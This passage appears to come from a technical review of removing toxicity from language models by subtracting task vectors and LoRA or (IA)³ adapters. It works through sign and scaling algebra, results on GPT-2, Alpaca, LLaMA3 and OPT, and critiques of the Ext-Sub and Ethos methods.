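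Ilharco and colleagues found that their vectors for different image tasks were almost perpendicular, with cosine similarities close to zero, and offer this as evidence of low interference. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because random vectors with that many dimensions are almost perpendicular too. Interference also depends on how sensitive one task's outputs are to the other task's vector, which the angle between the two vectors doesn't measure.

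Robot control is a harder test. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) subtracted vectors for ten skills, one at a time, from a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. With λ = 1, subtraction almost removed the target skill in five cases while partly preserving the model's other skills. It failed to suppress the target in three cases, and in the remaining two every skill collapsed. For the five skills that could be suppressed, they then tuned λ and tested new starting positions. The model never succeeded at the unwanted skill, but its other skills kept on average only 52% of their original success rate, ranging from 4% to 78%. Cosine similarity between the vectors did not explain the differences.

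The results depended heavily on λ. When Wang and colleagues removed a drawer-opening skill, reducing λ from 1 to 0.75 raised average success on three other skills from 38% to about 75%, and the robot still never opened the drawer. At λ = 1.5, subtraction destroyed all ten skills. An early error in a movement can cause later errors, as can one bad token in a text. Perplexity on human text may therefore understate the harm to text the model generates.

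### Toxicity or the style of comments

A toxic vector may contain more than toxicity. Ilharco and colleagues found that their task vectors for handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs were more alike than most pairs, apparently because all three tasks involve reading digits. A vector from toxic comments should likewise overlap with one from polite comments, since both kinds of comment tend to have short sentences, use informal spelling and reply to someone.

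Subtracting this shared part can lower toxicity too. The probability that a model writes a toxic comment is the probability that it writes a comment multiplied by the probability that the comment is toxic. An edit that only steers the model away from writing comments lowers the first probability, but when a user asks for a comment, it is just as likely to be toxic as before.

The prompt in the GPT-2 experiment already reads like the start of a comment, so the fall in toxicity in the text that follows probably isn't only a change of style. Without a vector built from harmless comments for comparison, this is a guess.

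There is evidence that toxic vectors contain unrelated material. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) removes the components that a toxic vector shares with other task vectors before subtracting it. Using more vectors to identify the shared components slowed the loss of accuracy on a control task as the subtraction got stronger.

### Worse prediction and less toxic writing

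The expansion describes how well a model predicts toxic comments that people wrote, whereas a toxicity rate measures how often the model itself writes toxic text. One can change without the other. Suppose a model writes only two toxic texts, one with probability 3% and the other with probability 0.1%, and an edit makes the rarer text a thousand times less likely without changing the other's probability. The average negative log probability of the two texts rises by about 3.5, which is a large increase, but the toxicity rate only falls from 3.1% to 3.0%.

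A model can also stop producing abusive text because it no longer writes English. This happened to GPT-2 Large after gradient ascent. Its toxicity rate fell to 0%, but its output had an average Detoxify toxicity score of 0.45, compared with 0.06 for the original model.

Experiments are therefore needed to establish the link between prediction and writing. The GPT-2 experiments support it because they measured generated text directly and perplexity changed by at most half a point.

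### When negation provably works

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, prove conditions under which subtraction works, without assuming that the model is linear. Their model is a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2, but with only one layer and one attention head. It sorts sequences of tokens into two classes. Each task has a pattern μ, and the correct class depends only on whether μ or its opposite, −μ, appears more often in the sequence.

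They combine two task vectors, θ + τ₁ − λτ₂, and ask when the model does well on task 1 and badly on task 2. The answer depends on α, the dot product of the two patterns:

- If the tasks are unrelated (α = 0), any λ of zero or more works, with an extra error on task 1 that grows at most in proportion to λ.
- If they conflict (α < 0), subtraction works over a range of λ.
- If they are aligned (α > 0), the theorem doesn't guarantee that subtraction works for any λ.

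An experiment with coloured digits showed the same pattern. The tasks were to tell odd digits from even ones, with colours that gave a clue to the answer. When the tasks were unrelated, subtraction lowered accuracy on task 2 to 50%, no better than chance, and kept accuracy on task 1 at 95%. When the tasks were aligned, not subtracting worked best.

The theorem's setting differs greatly from detoxification, and not only because its model is small. The weights θ start out random, so the model has never learned task 2, and λ = 0, which removes nothing, already counts as success for unrelated tasks. GPT-2 can write abuse before fine-tuning, and the theorem doesn't cover removing an ability the model started with. Toxic and ordinary writing also share vocabulary and grammar, so they probably resemble aligned tasks more than unrelated ones.

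*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) also has a result on negation, but it defines the negated weights as θ_ft − τ, which are the original weights. The result therefore only shows that the original model does worse on the task than the fine-tuned one.

Li and colleagues also tried subtraction on a real language model, Phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice*, then subtracted a vector trained on the first Harry Potter book alone. With λ = 1, the overlap between the model's output and that book fell by 37%. Subtraction also reduced overlap with the books the vector wasn't trained on, by 35% for the second Harry Potter book and 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*.

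Li and colleagues prove that, in their one-layer model, replacing each weight change with a rank-one matrix, the product of one column and one row of numbers, barely affects these guarantees. They attribute this to each task having only one pattern, and expect more complex tasks to need a higher rank, though still far below the size of the full matrix. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that task vectors in larger networks have a similar low-rank structure at each layer.

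## Subtracting a LoRA adapter

If the weight change that makes a model toxic has low rank, a developer can use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) to train it in that form from the start. Researchers at Microsoft introduced LoRA in 2021 as an alternative that takes less compute than full fine-tuning, which can change every weight in the model. When Zhang and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter on toxic comments and subtracted it from GPT-2 Large, the toxicity rate fell from 5.8% to 0.1%. Subtracting the task vector from full fine-tuning had lowered it only to 2.0%.

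### How LoRA works

Most of a transformer's weights are in large matrices. A matrix W with d rows and k columns turns a list x of k numbers into a list h of d numbers. LoRA leaves W frozen and adds the output of two much smaller matrices, A and B:

h = Wx + BAx

A is an r × k matrix that reduces the input to r numbers, and B is a d × r matrix that expands them to d numbers. The product BA has the same shape as W, but its rank is at most r, so every change it makes to h is a linear combination of the same r directions. The developer chooses r, often 8 or 16.

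Training then adjusts r(d + k) numbers instead of dk. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a matrix in LLaMA2-7B with 11,008 rows and 4,096 columns, which has 45,088,768 weights. With r = 4, B has 44,032 numbers and A has 16,384, a total of 60,416, or about one for every 750 weights in W. Memory use for the whole model falls by much less, from about 60 GB to 23 GB, because the computer still has to hold the frozen weights.

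According to Hugging Face's *LoRA* documentation, training normally starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. BA is then zero, so the model begins unchanged. If both matrices started at zero, training could not change them, because the gradient for each is a product that includes the other.

LoRA training changes W to W + BA, so the task vector for W is (W + BA) − W = BA. The trained adapter is therefore a compressed task vector, which makes it convenient to subtract. Most software multiplies BA by a fixed number, α/r, which the developer sets before training, but the formulas below leave it out.

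### Changing the sign

To subtract the adapter, a developer needs W − BA. The obvious way is to change the sign of every number in the adapter file, as one would with an ordinary task vector. This has no effect, because (−B)(−A) = BA. One-number matrices are enough to show it, with W = 10, B = 2 and A = 3:

| Edit | B | A | BA | W + BA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic adapter, unchanged | 2 | 3 | 6 | 16 |
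| Both signs flipped | −2 | −3 | 6 | 16 |
| Only B flipped | −2 | 3 | −6 | 4 |
| Only A flipped | 2 | −3 | −6 | 4 |

Zhang and colleagues therefore flip the sign of only B. When they flipped both matrices on GPT-2 Large, they got exactly the same results as with the toxic adapter, a toxicity rate of 34.3% and a perplexity of 17.

They derive a similar rule for (IA)³, an even smaller kind of adapter that trains three vectors per layer. Two of them act on attention, where the model compares a token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to decide how much of each one's value to use. One of these vectors multiplies the keys and the other the values, number by number. The third multiplies the inner activations of the feed-forward network, the other main part of a layer.

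Each multiplier l starts at 1, so training it changes an activation h by (l − 1)h. Reversing that change gives h − (l − 1)h = (2 − l)h, so the edited model replaces l with 2 − l. If toxic training raised a multiplier from 1 to 1.3, the edited model uses 0.7. Flipping the sign instead would give −1.3 and turn an activation of 10 into −13. When Zhang and colleagues flipped the signs throughout GPT-2 Large, perplexity rose from 16.44 to 844.

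### Scaling and combining adapters

Suppose full subtraction is too strong and λ should be 0.5. The update in the example should then be −3. Multiplying both factors by 0.5 gives (−1)(1.5) = −1.5 instead, because (λB)(λA) = λ²BA, so only one factor should be scaled. The mistake is easy to miss in an experiment that tries many values of λ and keeps the best, since the edit still gets stronger as λ rises. But the reported λ then isn't comparable to the λ used in full fine-tuning.

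Zhang and colleagues write the scaled edit as ⊖λθ, where θ stands for both factors and ⊖ means flipping the sign of B. Read literally, this scales the update by λ². AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters*, the documentation for another software library, describes the same scaling in a rule "following Zhang et al." The rule multiplies A by |λ| and B by λ, so a weight of −0.5 removes only a quarter of the update. The notation alone doesn't establish how the original code scaled the update, but the GPT-2 adapter is unaffected because λ was 1.

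For (IA)³, the experiment presumably replaced each multiplier l with 1 − λ(l − 1), rather than with 2 − λl as the notation literally implies. With λ = 0.6, a multiplier that had stayed at 1 during training would remain 1 under the first formula but become 1.4 under the second. Increases of that size throughout the network would probably ruin its predictions, yet the edit with λ = 0.6 raised perplexity by only about half a point.

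Users of AdapterHub's library can also make this sign error. Its default method for LoRA multiplies both factors by the chosen weight, so giving a single toxic adapter a weight of −1 has the same effect as a weight of +1. The library also normalises the weights by default. If it divides them by their sum, a single −1 becomes +1 even under the rule that flips only the sign of B.

Combining two adapters causes a different error. Take one adapter with B₁ = 2 and A₁ = 3, and another with B₂ = 1 and A₂ = 4. Their updates are 6 and 4, so together they should change the weight by 10. Adding the factors first gives (2 + 1)(3 + 4) = 21. In general,

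(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

and the last two products, the cross terms, pair each adapter's B with the other's A. They don't correspond to anything either adapter learned. They also depend on how the training happened to split each update. The first adapter would do exactly the same thing with factors 1 and 6, but the combined update would then be 20.

Developers can avoid cross terms by computing each product BA before adding or subtracting. AdapterHub offers this option and uses singular value decomposition to factor the result into two small matrices. The difference between two rank-r updates can have rank 2r, so reducing it to rank r may lose part of it. Placing B₁ and −λB₂ side by side, and A₁ above A₂, gives B₁A₁ − λB₂A₂ exactly, with an adapter of rank 2r.

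Cross terms don't always do harm. In *Language and Task Arithmetic with Parameter-Efficient Layers for Zero-Shot Summarization* (2023), Chronopoulou, Pfeiffer and colleagues combined LoRA adapters number by number on Google's PaLM 2 to produce summaries in languages for which they had no example summaries. They started with an adapter trained on English summaries, added one trained on text in the target language and subtracted one trained on English text. Across 11 languages, the average score for overlap with reference summaries was 24.2 for the summary adapter alone, 24.4 with the target-language adapter added and 25.0 with the English-text adapter subtracted as well.

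Subtracting both factors gives the English update B₂A₂ a plus sign, because the two minus signs cancel. The method can still work if all the adapters have nearly the same A, because the language adapters' A matrices then cancel, leaving the summary adapter's A, and the English B keeps its minus sign. Adapters that start from the same random A and change it little would meet this condition.

### Results on GPT-2 Large

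Zhang and colleagues trained their toxic adapters on the same 32,464 comments as the fully fine-tuned model. They used rank 8 and applied LoRA only to the query and value matrices. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers, and these matrices are 1,280 by 1,280, so each adapter has about 1.5 million parameters, or 0.2% as many as the full model.

For each method, they tried values of λ up to 1 in steps of 0.1. They used the same prompt and classifier as Ilharco and colleagues, and the same half-point limit on the increase in Wikipedia perplexity.

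| Model | Average toxicity score | Toxicity rate | Reference perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unedited | 0.10 | 5.8% | 16.44 |
| Toxic, full fine-tuning | 0.59 | 50.2% | 16.46 |
| Toxic, LoRA | 0.43 | 34.3% | 17.00 |
| Toxic, (IA)³ | 0.26 | 20.5% | 17.33 |
| Full fine-tuning subtracted, λ = 0.5 | 0.04 | 2.0% | 16.94 |
| LoRA subtracted, λ = 1 | 0.01 | 0.1% | 16.67 |
| (IA)³ subtracted, λ = 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.9% | 16.92 |

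LoRA's rate of 0.1% is one toxic text in 1,000, with a 95% Wilson interval from about 0.02% to 0.6%. The interval for full fine-tuning runs from 1.3% to 3.1%, so sampling error doesn't explain LoRA's advantage on this prompt. The advantage of (IA)³ over full fine-tuning is much less clear, with nine toxic texts against twenty.

LoRA had both lower toxicity and lower perplexity than full fine-tuning, and the different values of λ don't explain this advantage either. Full fine-tuning would presumably have left more toxicity with a smaller λ, and would have exceeded the perplexity limit with a larger one. LoRA's perplexity was still 0.27 points below that limit at λ = 1, the largest value tested.

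But part of the fall may come from a change of subject. Zhang and colleagues print two continuations from each of several models. Unedited GPT-2 produced a complaint about someone's behaviour on a forum, while the model with the subtracted LoRA adapter wrote about an arts festival for children and about designing a story. Two texts per model are too few to establish a pattern, but they are what we would expect if the toxic adapter had also learned the style of online comments and subtracting it had removed some of that style.

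### Whether fewer changed weights do less harm

Zhang and colleagues suggest that LoRA and (IA)³ did better because they change far fewer weights and so are less likely to disturb unrelated abilities. This is plausible, but their results don't fit this explanation well.

Training fewer values does not by itself make subtraction work better. (IA)³ trains about 276,000 values in GPT-2 Large, less than a fifth of LoRA's total, yet subtracting it left more toxicity and raised perplexity more than subtracting LoRA did. LoRA also changes far more weights than it trains. The product BA changes nearly every entry in 72 matrices, or about 118 million weights (15% of the model), though only in a few directions per matrix.

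The results for the toxic models are harder to reconcile with the explanation. Before subtraction, LoRA had raised Wikipedia perplexity by 0.56 points and (IA)³ by 0.89, while full fine-tuning had raised it by only 0.02. So the adapters disturbed ordinary prediction more than full fine-tuning did when they made the model toxic, and LoRA disturbed it less only when its effect was subtracted.

For full fine-tuning, the second-order expansion for the loss gave a slope of about −0.04 and a curvature of 0.08 on Wikipedia text. Fitting LoRA's two perplexities in the same way gives a slope of +0.01 and a curvature of 0.05. A positive slope means that the first small step away from toxicity slightly improves the model's predictions of Wikipedia. At λ = 1, about three-quarters of the predicted difference in loss between the methods comes from the slopes, and the rest from LoRA's lower curvature. With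 only two measurements per method, this is only weak evidence that the direction of the change mattered more than its size.

LoRA training also used a learning rate 50 times as high as full fine-tuning, ran for ten epochs instead of five, and used batches three times as large. The toxic adapter had learned less toxicity, with a rate of 34.3% against 50.2% for the fully fine-tuned model. In the image experiments of Ilharco and colleagues, a smaller gain from fine-tuning tended to mean less forgetting after subtraction, so LoRA did well despite an apparent disadvantage. But learning less from the comments might instead have helped, if the extra things full fine-tuning learned included details unrelated to toxicity.

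A cleaner experiment would train both models until they were equally toxic, then compare them at the same perplexity over several training runs. Fine-tuning only the query and value matrices, without the low-rank constraint, would also show whether LoRA's advantage comes from its low rank or from the choice of matrices. On the present evidence, LoRA subtraction worked better on GPT-2 Large, but the reason is unknown.

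### Detoxifying an instruction-following model

GPT-2 only continues text, but Zhang and colleagues also tried subtraction on Alpaca-LoRA, a version of Meta's LLaMA with a LoRA adapter that makes it follow instructions. Subtraction is more complicated for this model because it still needs that adapter after the edit.

To get examples of toxic answers to instructions, they took toxic comments from Civil Comments and asked ChatGPT to guess an instruction that could have produced each one, using 103 examples written by GPT-4 as a guide. After they removed ChatGPT's refusals, 26,792 pairs remained. They continued training the Alpaca adapter on these pairs, then subtracted only the change this training made, with λ = 0.4. Subtracting the whole toxic adapter would also have reversed the original instruction training.

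The test used 100 toxic and 100 normal instructions, which GPT-4 had written for unseen comments. GPT-4 also scored the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 10.

| | Toxic instructions, before | Toxic instructions, after | Normal instructions, before | Normal instructions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity rate | 20% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Average toxicity score | 0.321 | 0.158 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Helpfulness | 6.85 | 7.13 | 7.87 | 7.63 |

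The test used only 100 instructions, so the 14-point fall from 20% to 6% has a rough 95% interval of 5 to 23 points. The effect is probably real, but the edit left proportionally more toxicity than it did in GPT-2. The test was also milder than the word "toxic" suggests, because an instruction counted as toxic if its Detoxify score was above just 0.01. For example, one of the toxic instructions asks the model to describe people who express foolish opinions.

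The helpfulness scores partly measure harmlessness. When told to insult someone on the internet, the original model wrote an insult and got a 1, while the edited model refused and got a 10. The refusal surprised Zhang and colleagues because the training data contained nothing similar. The toxic pairs may have taught the model to comply with such requests, in which case subtracting the change would have made compliance less likely. The edit did not change the answer to a question about Justin Trudeau's intelligence. Both models said that he is not intelligent, which Detoxify scored at only 0.023.

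Three of the paper's authors compared pairs of answers from the edited and original models, shown in random order. On toxic instructions, they preferred the edited model in 36% of cases and the original in 24%, with the rest tied. On normal instructions, they preferred the edited model in 27% and the original in 31%. They agreed 78% of the time on the 50 pairs that all three rated. People with no stake in the method would have been better judges. The difference on toxic instructions is also small enough that one at least as large would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

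On normal instructions, the average score from GPT-4 fell by 0.24 points after the edit, and human ratings were also slightly better for the original model. Neither difference is large, but a test with 100 instructions is too small to rule out a modest loss. The results therefore don't fully support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the edit doesn't sacrifice performance.

The algebra of adapters matters here, because λ is no longer 1. Write the Alpaca factors as B and A, and the toxic ones as B + b and A + a. Multiplying out each adapter before subtracting gives the intended result:

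BA − λ(Ba + bA + ba)

Subtracting the changes in both factors gives almost the same:

(B − λb)(A − λa) = BA − λ(Ba + bA) + λ²ba

Only the term ba differs, and it is small if the toxic training changed both factors only slightly. So ordinary subtraction of all the adapter's numbers, which fails for a single adapter, works well when one adapter was trained starting from another.

However, the paper's formula uses ⊖, which negates only B. With λ = 0.4, applying the formula literally would strengthen the Alpaca adapter's update by 80% even if toxic training had changed nothing. The small change in helpfulness makes it less likely that the code applied the formula literally, but doesn't show which calculation it performed.

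### Newer models

*Reveal and Release* tested plain LoRA subtraction on two newer models as a baseline for its own method. The results were much less encouraging than on GPT-2. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2 (a smaller collection of Wikipedia articles) and expected maximum toxicity on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, as scored by Perspective.

| Model | Reference perplexity | Toxicity, challenging prompts | Toxicity, other prompts |
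|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, unedited | 7.21 | 0.731 | 0.299 |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, adapter subtracted | 10.41 | 0.448 | 0.187 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, unedited | 5.03 | 0.846 | 0.352 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, adapter subtracted | 132.43 | 0.344 | 0.335 |

Subtraction made LLaMA3 clearly less toxic but raised its perplexity by 44%, compared with 1.4% for GPT-2 Large. It seems to have broken Mistral. Mistral's perplexity became enormous, and its toxicity became almost the same on both sets of prompts, as if the prompt no longer had much influence on what it wrote. Limiting the increase in perplexity to half a point would have excluded both edits. A smaller λ would have changed the models less, so the results don't show that subtraction must fail on them, only that it can do serious damage without such a limit.

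The training text also affected perplexity. The LLaMA3 adapter in the table was trained on toxic text written by people. *Reveal and Release* also prompted LLaMA3 to produce toxic text and trained an adapter on that. At similar toxicity, subtracting this adapter gave a perplexity of 7.81 instead of 10.40, even with λ = 3. This is probably because the generated text is already in the model's own style, so the adapter has less to learn besides toxicity.

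### Rank, layers and initialisation

Zhang and colleagues used one rank per experiment, 8 for GPT-2 and 16 for Alpaca. The closest evidence on other ranks comes from *LUNE* (2025), which makes models forget by training an adapter on negative examples, without subtraction. It compared ranks of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 on four datasets. Higher ranks generally improved both forgetting and performance on other material, with most of the gain between 2 and 16.

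That result may not carry over to subtraction. In *LUNE*, extra capacity helps the adapter learn the desired behaviour. A toxic adapter with a higher rank can learn more about both abuse and how commenters write, and subtraction reverses both. Mao and colleagues report that the weight change in full fine-tuning has 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA update, and full fine-tuning worked less well for subtraction on GPT-2. This is weak evidence that a low rank helps, because many other things also differed.

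The choice of matrices may matter more. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) switched off parts of an adapter trained for reasoning. The parts in the feed-forward networks affected the model's output much more than those in attention, and middle to late layers mattered most. Without its attention parts, the adapted model still did better than the original on reasoning tests. Zhang and colleagues put LoRA only in attention, so their toxic adapter couldn't change the feed-forward networks. If toxicity works like reasoning in this respect, they may have left out the most effective place to train. They may also have avoided the places where an edit does the most damage.

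The linear training that made subtraction more precise in image models also has a LoRA version. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) found that it reduced interference between tasks in CLIP, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. On the small language model T5, the results were mixed and depended on the pair of tasks.

Zhang and colleagues tested initialisation only when combining several adapters, either by addition alone or by both addition and subtraction. Starting the adapters from different random A matrices slightly reduced the benefit of merging them, which fits the algebra of cross terms. A single adapter has no cross terms, so a different random A can affect subtraction only by changing what the adapter learns. The 2025 review *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* describes a more deliberate approach that concentrates the initial update on the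 weights most important to the unwanted knowledge.

Flipping the sign of B gives the wrong result with some newer initialisations. Hugging Face describes one called PiSSA, which starts B and A from the largest components of W. To keep the model unchanged at the start, PiSSA subtracts the starting product B₀A₀ from the frozen matrix. Suppose W = 10 and B₀A₀ = 5, so the frozen weight is 5. If toxic training raises the product to 6, the toxic model's weight is 11. The task vector is then 1, and subtracting it from W should give 9, but flipping the sign of B gives 5 − 6 = −1. The correct task vector is BA − B₀A₀, so a developer needs to keep the starting factors as well as the trained ones.

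## Separating toxicity from general ability

A toxic vector also contains what fine-tuning taught the model about the style of comments, and perhaps about English in general, so subtracting it reverses those changes too. Write the vector as

τ = c + d

where c is the shared component, the part that the toxic vector has in common with vectors from harmless fine-tuning, and d is everything else. Plain subtraction removes λc along with λd. A developer who could find c would subtract only λd, and could probably use a larger λ before the model broke.

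Finding c is difficult because c depends on which harmless fine-tuning the developer compares with and on what "in common" means for lists of millions of numbers. The methods Ext-Sub, Ethos and DeVec each define "in common" differently.

### Damage from plain subtraction

Gao, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Ethos*, trained LoRA adapters on toxic comments from Civil Comments and subtracted them from three sizes of OPT, Meta's family of open language models. With λ = 0.6, the toxicity rate of the largest, OPT-1.3B, fell from 15.5% to 1.0%. But its perplexity on WikiText-103 rose by a third, from 12.5 to 16.6, far more than the half-point limit in the GPT-2 experiments. Perplexity rose by about 9% in the two smaller models.

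Training on toxic text had made all three models up to 2% better at predicting Wikipedia. So the toxic vector contains something that helps with ordinary text, as it would if it had a shared component. But reversing such a small gain doesn't explain a 33% loss. In OPT-1.3B, perplexity rose steeply only when λ went above 0.5, so the edit had probably also moved the model out of the range where it responds roughly linearly.

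The damage can also show up in tests of other abilities. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) reports that plain subtraction lowered the toxicity of LLaMA-2-7B on RealToxicityPrompts from 51.4 to 17.3. On ToxiGen, a benchmark of about 250,000 machine-written toxic and harmless texts, toxicity fell only from 79.1 to 73.1. The average score on four control tasks fell from 35.9 to 31.5. The score on school mathematics didn't fall, but the score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, fell from 39.0 to 30.1.

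In *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA-7B a LoRA adapter for following instructions, then subtracted a second adapter trained on answers that ChatGPT had made false on purpose. On one test question, about whether a tortoise or a hare is faster in real life, the unedited model wrongly chose the tortoise. With λ = 0.6, the edited model kept repeating that the tortoise has a strong shell to protect it from harm. With λ = 1, it alternated between the two animals line after line, mostly giving the same reason for both.

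Hu and colleagues saw a similar trend when they subtracted a toxic adapter. To exclude broken models, they accepted only edits with an average repetition score below 20. This score is the percentage of four-token sequences in an answer that have already occurred in it. Under that limit, the best λ for plain subtraction was only 0.4 with one instruction adapter and 0.2 with another. The toxicity rate fell from 12.5% to 10.0% with the first adapter and rose from 14.5% to 16.0% with the second.

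### Ext-Sub

Hu and colleagues' remedy, Ext-Sub ("extraction before subtraction"), compares the toxic adapter with a normal instruction adapter and tries to subtract only what is specific to the toxic one. It uses the product BA of each adapter, which avoids the sign errors caused by subtracting B and A separately.

The method treats each row of these products as a vector. Call a row of the instruction adapter m and the matching row of the toxic adapter t. For each pair of rows, Ext-Sub does the following:

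1. Divide each row by its length and add the results, s = m/|m| + t/|t|. This gives a direction halfway between the two rows.
2. Project t onto that direction to get the shared part, t_shared = (t·s / s·s) s.
3. Subtract the shared part from t to get the toxic part, t_toxic = t − t_shared.
4. Replace m with m − λ t_toxic.

Take rows with only two numbers, m = (5, 0) and t = (3, 4). Both have length 5, so s = (1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8). Then t·s = 8 and s·s = 3.2, which makes the shared part 2.5 × (1.6, 0.8) = (4, 2). The toxic part is (3, 4) − (4, 2) = (−1, 2). With λ = 1, the two methods give:

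| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction adapter, m | 5 | 0 |
| Toxic adapter, t | 3 | 4 |
| Plain subtraction, m − t | 2 | −4 |
| Ext-Sub, m − t_toxic | 6 | −2 |

Instruction training changed only the first number. Plain subtraction undoes more than half of that change, while Ext-Sub makes it larger.

This isn't peculiar to the example. Whatever the angle between the rows, t·s / s·s equals |t|/2, so the shared part is always half of |t| times s. Substituting this into the last step gives

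new row = (1 + λ|t| / 2|m|) m − (λ/2) t

Ext-Sub therefore does plain subtraction with half the λ and also strengthens the instruction adapter. The formula doesn't really measure how much the adapters overlap, because it always treats half of |t| times s as shared, even when the two rows are perpendicular.

The formula explains some of the results. Hu and colleagues found that Ext-Sub reduces toxicity slightly less than plain subtraction at the same λ, as we would expect if it subtracts half as much of the toxic adapter. Ext-Sub also stays fluent at λ = 2, where it subtracts the full toxic adapter. Plain subtraction removes the full adapter at λ = 1, well past the point where Hu and colleagues found text starting to repeat. These two edits differ only in the instruction adapter, which Ext-Sub strengthens to twice its original strength at λ = 2 if the rows are equally long. This added strength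 must keep the text fluent.

For the toxicity test, Hu and colleagues used the toxic instruction pairs that Zhang and colleagues made from Civil Comments, and the same 200 test instructions. They trained two instruction adapters, one on Alpaca-GPT4 and one on WizardLM, both collections of instructions with model-written answers. The last column of the table shows the average score on tests of factual knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM) and reasoning (BBH).

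| Instruction adapter and edit | Average toxicity score | Toxicity rate | Average on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT4, no edit | 0.164 | 12.5% | 25.1 |
| Plain subtraction, λ = 0.4 | 0.135 | 10.0% | 24.5 |
| Ext-Sub, λ = 1 | 0.126 | 9.0% | 24.1 |
| Ext-Sub, λ = 2 | 0.108 | 6.0% | 22.6 |
| WizardLM, no edit | 0.207 | 14.5% | 25.0 |
| Plain subtraction, λ = 0.2 | 0.201 | 16.0% | 25.1 |
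| Ext-Sub, λ = 1 | 0.195 | 13.5% | 24.2 |
| Ext-Sub, λ = 1.4 | 0.169 | 10.5% | 23.7 |

Ext-Sub gave the lowest toxicity in both halves of the table. Each of the 200 answers counts for half a percentage point, so the best edit reduced toxic answers from 25 to 12. If we treat the answers as independent, the 95% interval for this reduction is about 1 to 12 percentage points. The difference between the 12 toxic answers from the best Ext-Sub edit and the 20 from plain subtraction could easily be chance. Hu and colleagues also seem to have chosen the best λ on the same 200 instructions, which makes the best edits look better than they would on new ones.

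Ext-Sub also lowered the scores on other tests more than plain subtraction did. With λ = 2, the model solved only 6.5% of the mathematics problems when it wrote out its reasoning, down from 11.5%, and its accuracy on BBH without written reasoning fell from 31.4% to 25.9%. Hu and colleagues conclude that neither method causes a significant loss of basic abilities, but their main comparison used edits meant to reduce false answers, with λ = 1 for Ext-Sub, and those edits did much less damage. For toxicity, Ext-Sub allowed a stronger edit before the text became repetitive, but the stronger edit lowered the other scores more. This does not show that Ext-Sub separates toxicity from general ability.

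The experiments lack a control that strengthens the instruction adapter without subtracting a toxic adapter. The instruction adapter is trained on polite answers, so strengthening it alone might reduce toxicity.

Hu and colleagues also tried the method on OPT-6.7B and with prefix-tuning, which trains extra vectors placed before the model's input instead of changing its weight matrices. Ext-Sub again did slightly better than plain subtraction. Its toxicity rate was 11.5% against 13.0% on OPT and 10.0% against 11.0% with prefix-tuning, differences of two or three answers.

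They then removed false answers and toxicity from the same model, one after the other, and the order affected the results. With the Alpaca-GPT4 adapter and λ = 1, the toxicity rate was 5.0% when they removed toxicity first and 7.0% when they removed it second. Removing toxicity first also gave a lower average toxicity score for both instruction adapters. The order matters because the second step in the formula strengthens everything left by the first, including the subtraction of the toxic adapter. Plain subtraction gives the same result in either order.

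Hu and colleagues warn that an edited adapter may have a high rank and take up more disk space, but the formula shows that the problem is small. Multiplying each row of BA by its own number is the same as multiplying the rows of B by the same numbers, which leaves the rank unchanged. The result therefore combines two rank-16 adapters and fits exactly into one of rank 32.

### Ethos

Ethos uses non-toxic comments for comparison. Gao and colleagues took about 23,000 toxic comments from Civil Comments and an equal number with a toxicity score of 0. They fine-tuned the original model on each set separately, using rank-16 LoRA adapters on the query and value matrices.

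The method then looks for the toxic part of the toxic vector with singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one input direction, v, by producing output in one direction, u, with strength s. Different pieces have perpendicular directions. For each weight matrix, Ethos goes through these steps:

1. Add the non-toxic adapter's update to the original matrix, and decompose the result into W = USVᵀ. The columns of U and V are the directions u and v.
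2. Express the toxic update ΔW in those directions, M = UᵀΔWV.
3. Find the largest entry of M, ignoring signs, and set every entry smaller than 3% of it to zero. Call the result M′.
4. Convert back to ordinary weights, ΔW′ = UM′Vᵀ.

The edited model is

θ_new = θ_pre + τ_clean − λτ′

where τ_clean is the task vector from non-toxic comments and τ′ is the toxic vector after filtering.

Suppose M has the entries 0.50, 0.20, −0.02 and 0.01. The cut-off is 0.03 × 0.50 = 0.015, so only the last entry becomes zero. Most of the entries that Gao and colleagues plotted for OPT-1.3B are close to zero, so even a low cut-off can remove many of them. They chose 3% after trying values from 1% to 9% on several models.

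The filter relies on Gao and colleagues' conjecture that the original model already has plenty of general knowledge, so further training should change it little, while toxic knowledge is newer to the model and should cause large changes. This is plausible for grammar but less convincing for the style of online comments, which might also require large changes in a model trained mostly on other text. The filter would then keep that style in the toxic vector, and subtracting the vector would remove the style from the model.

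To measure toxicity, Gao and colleagues generated 200 texts from each model, using the same prompt and classifier as in the GPT-2 experiments. They also ran Ethos without the filter and without the non-toxic vector. All the subtractions in the table use λ = 0.6.

| OPT-1.3B | Toxicity rate | Average toxicity score | Reference perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 15.5% | 0.222 | 12.52 |
| After toxic training | 52.0% | 0.590 | 12.42 |
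| Plain subtraction | 1.0% | 0.037 | 16.65 |
| Filter only | 1.5% | 0.045 | 16.60 |
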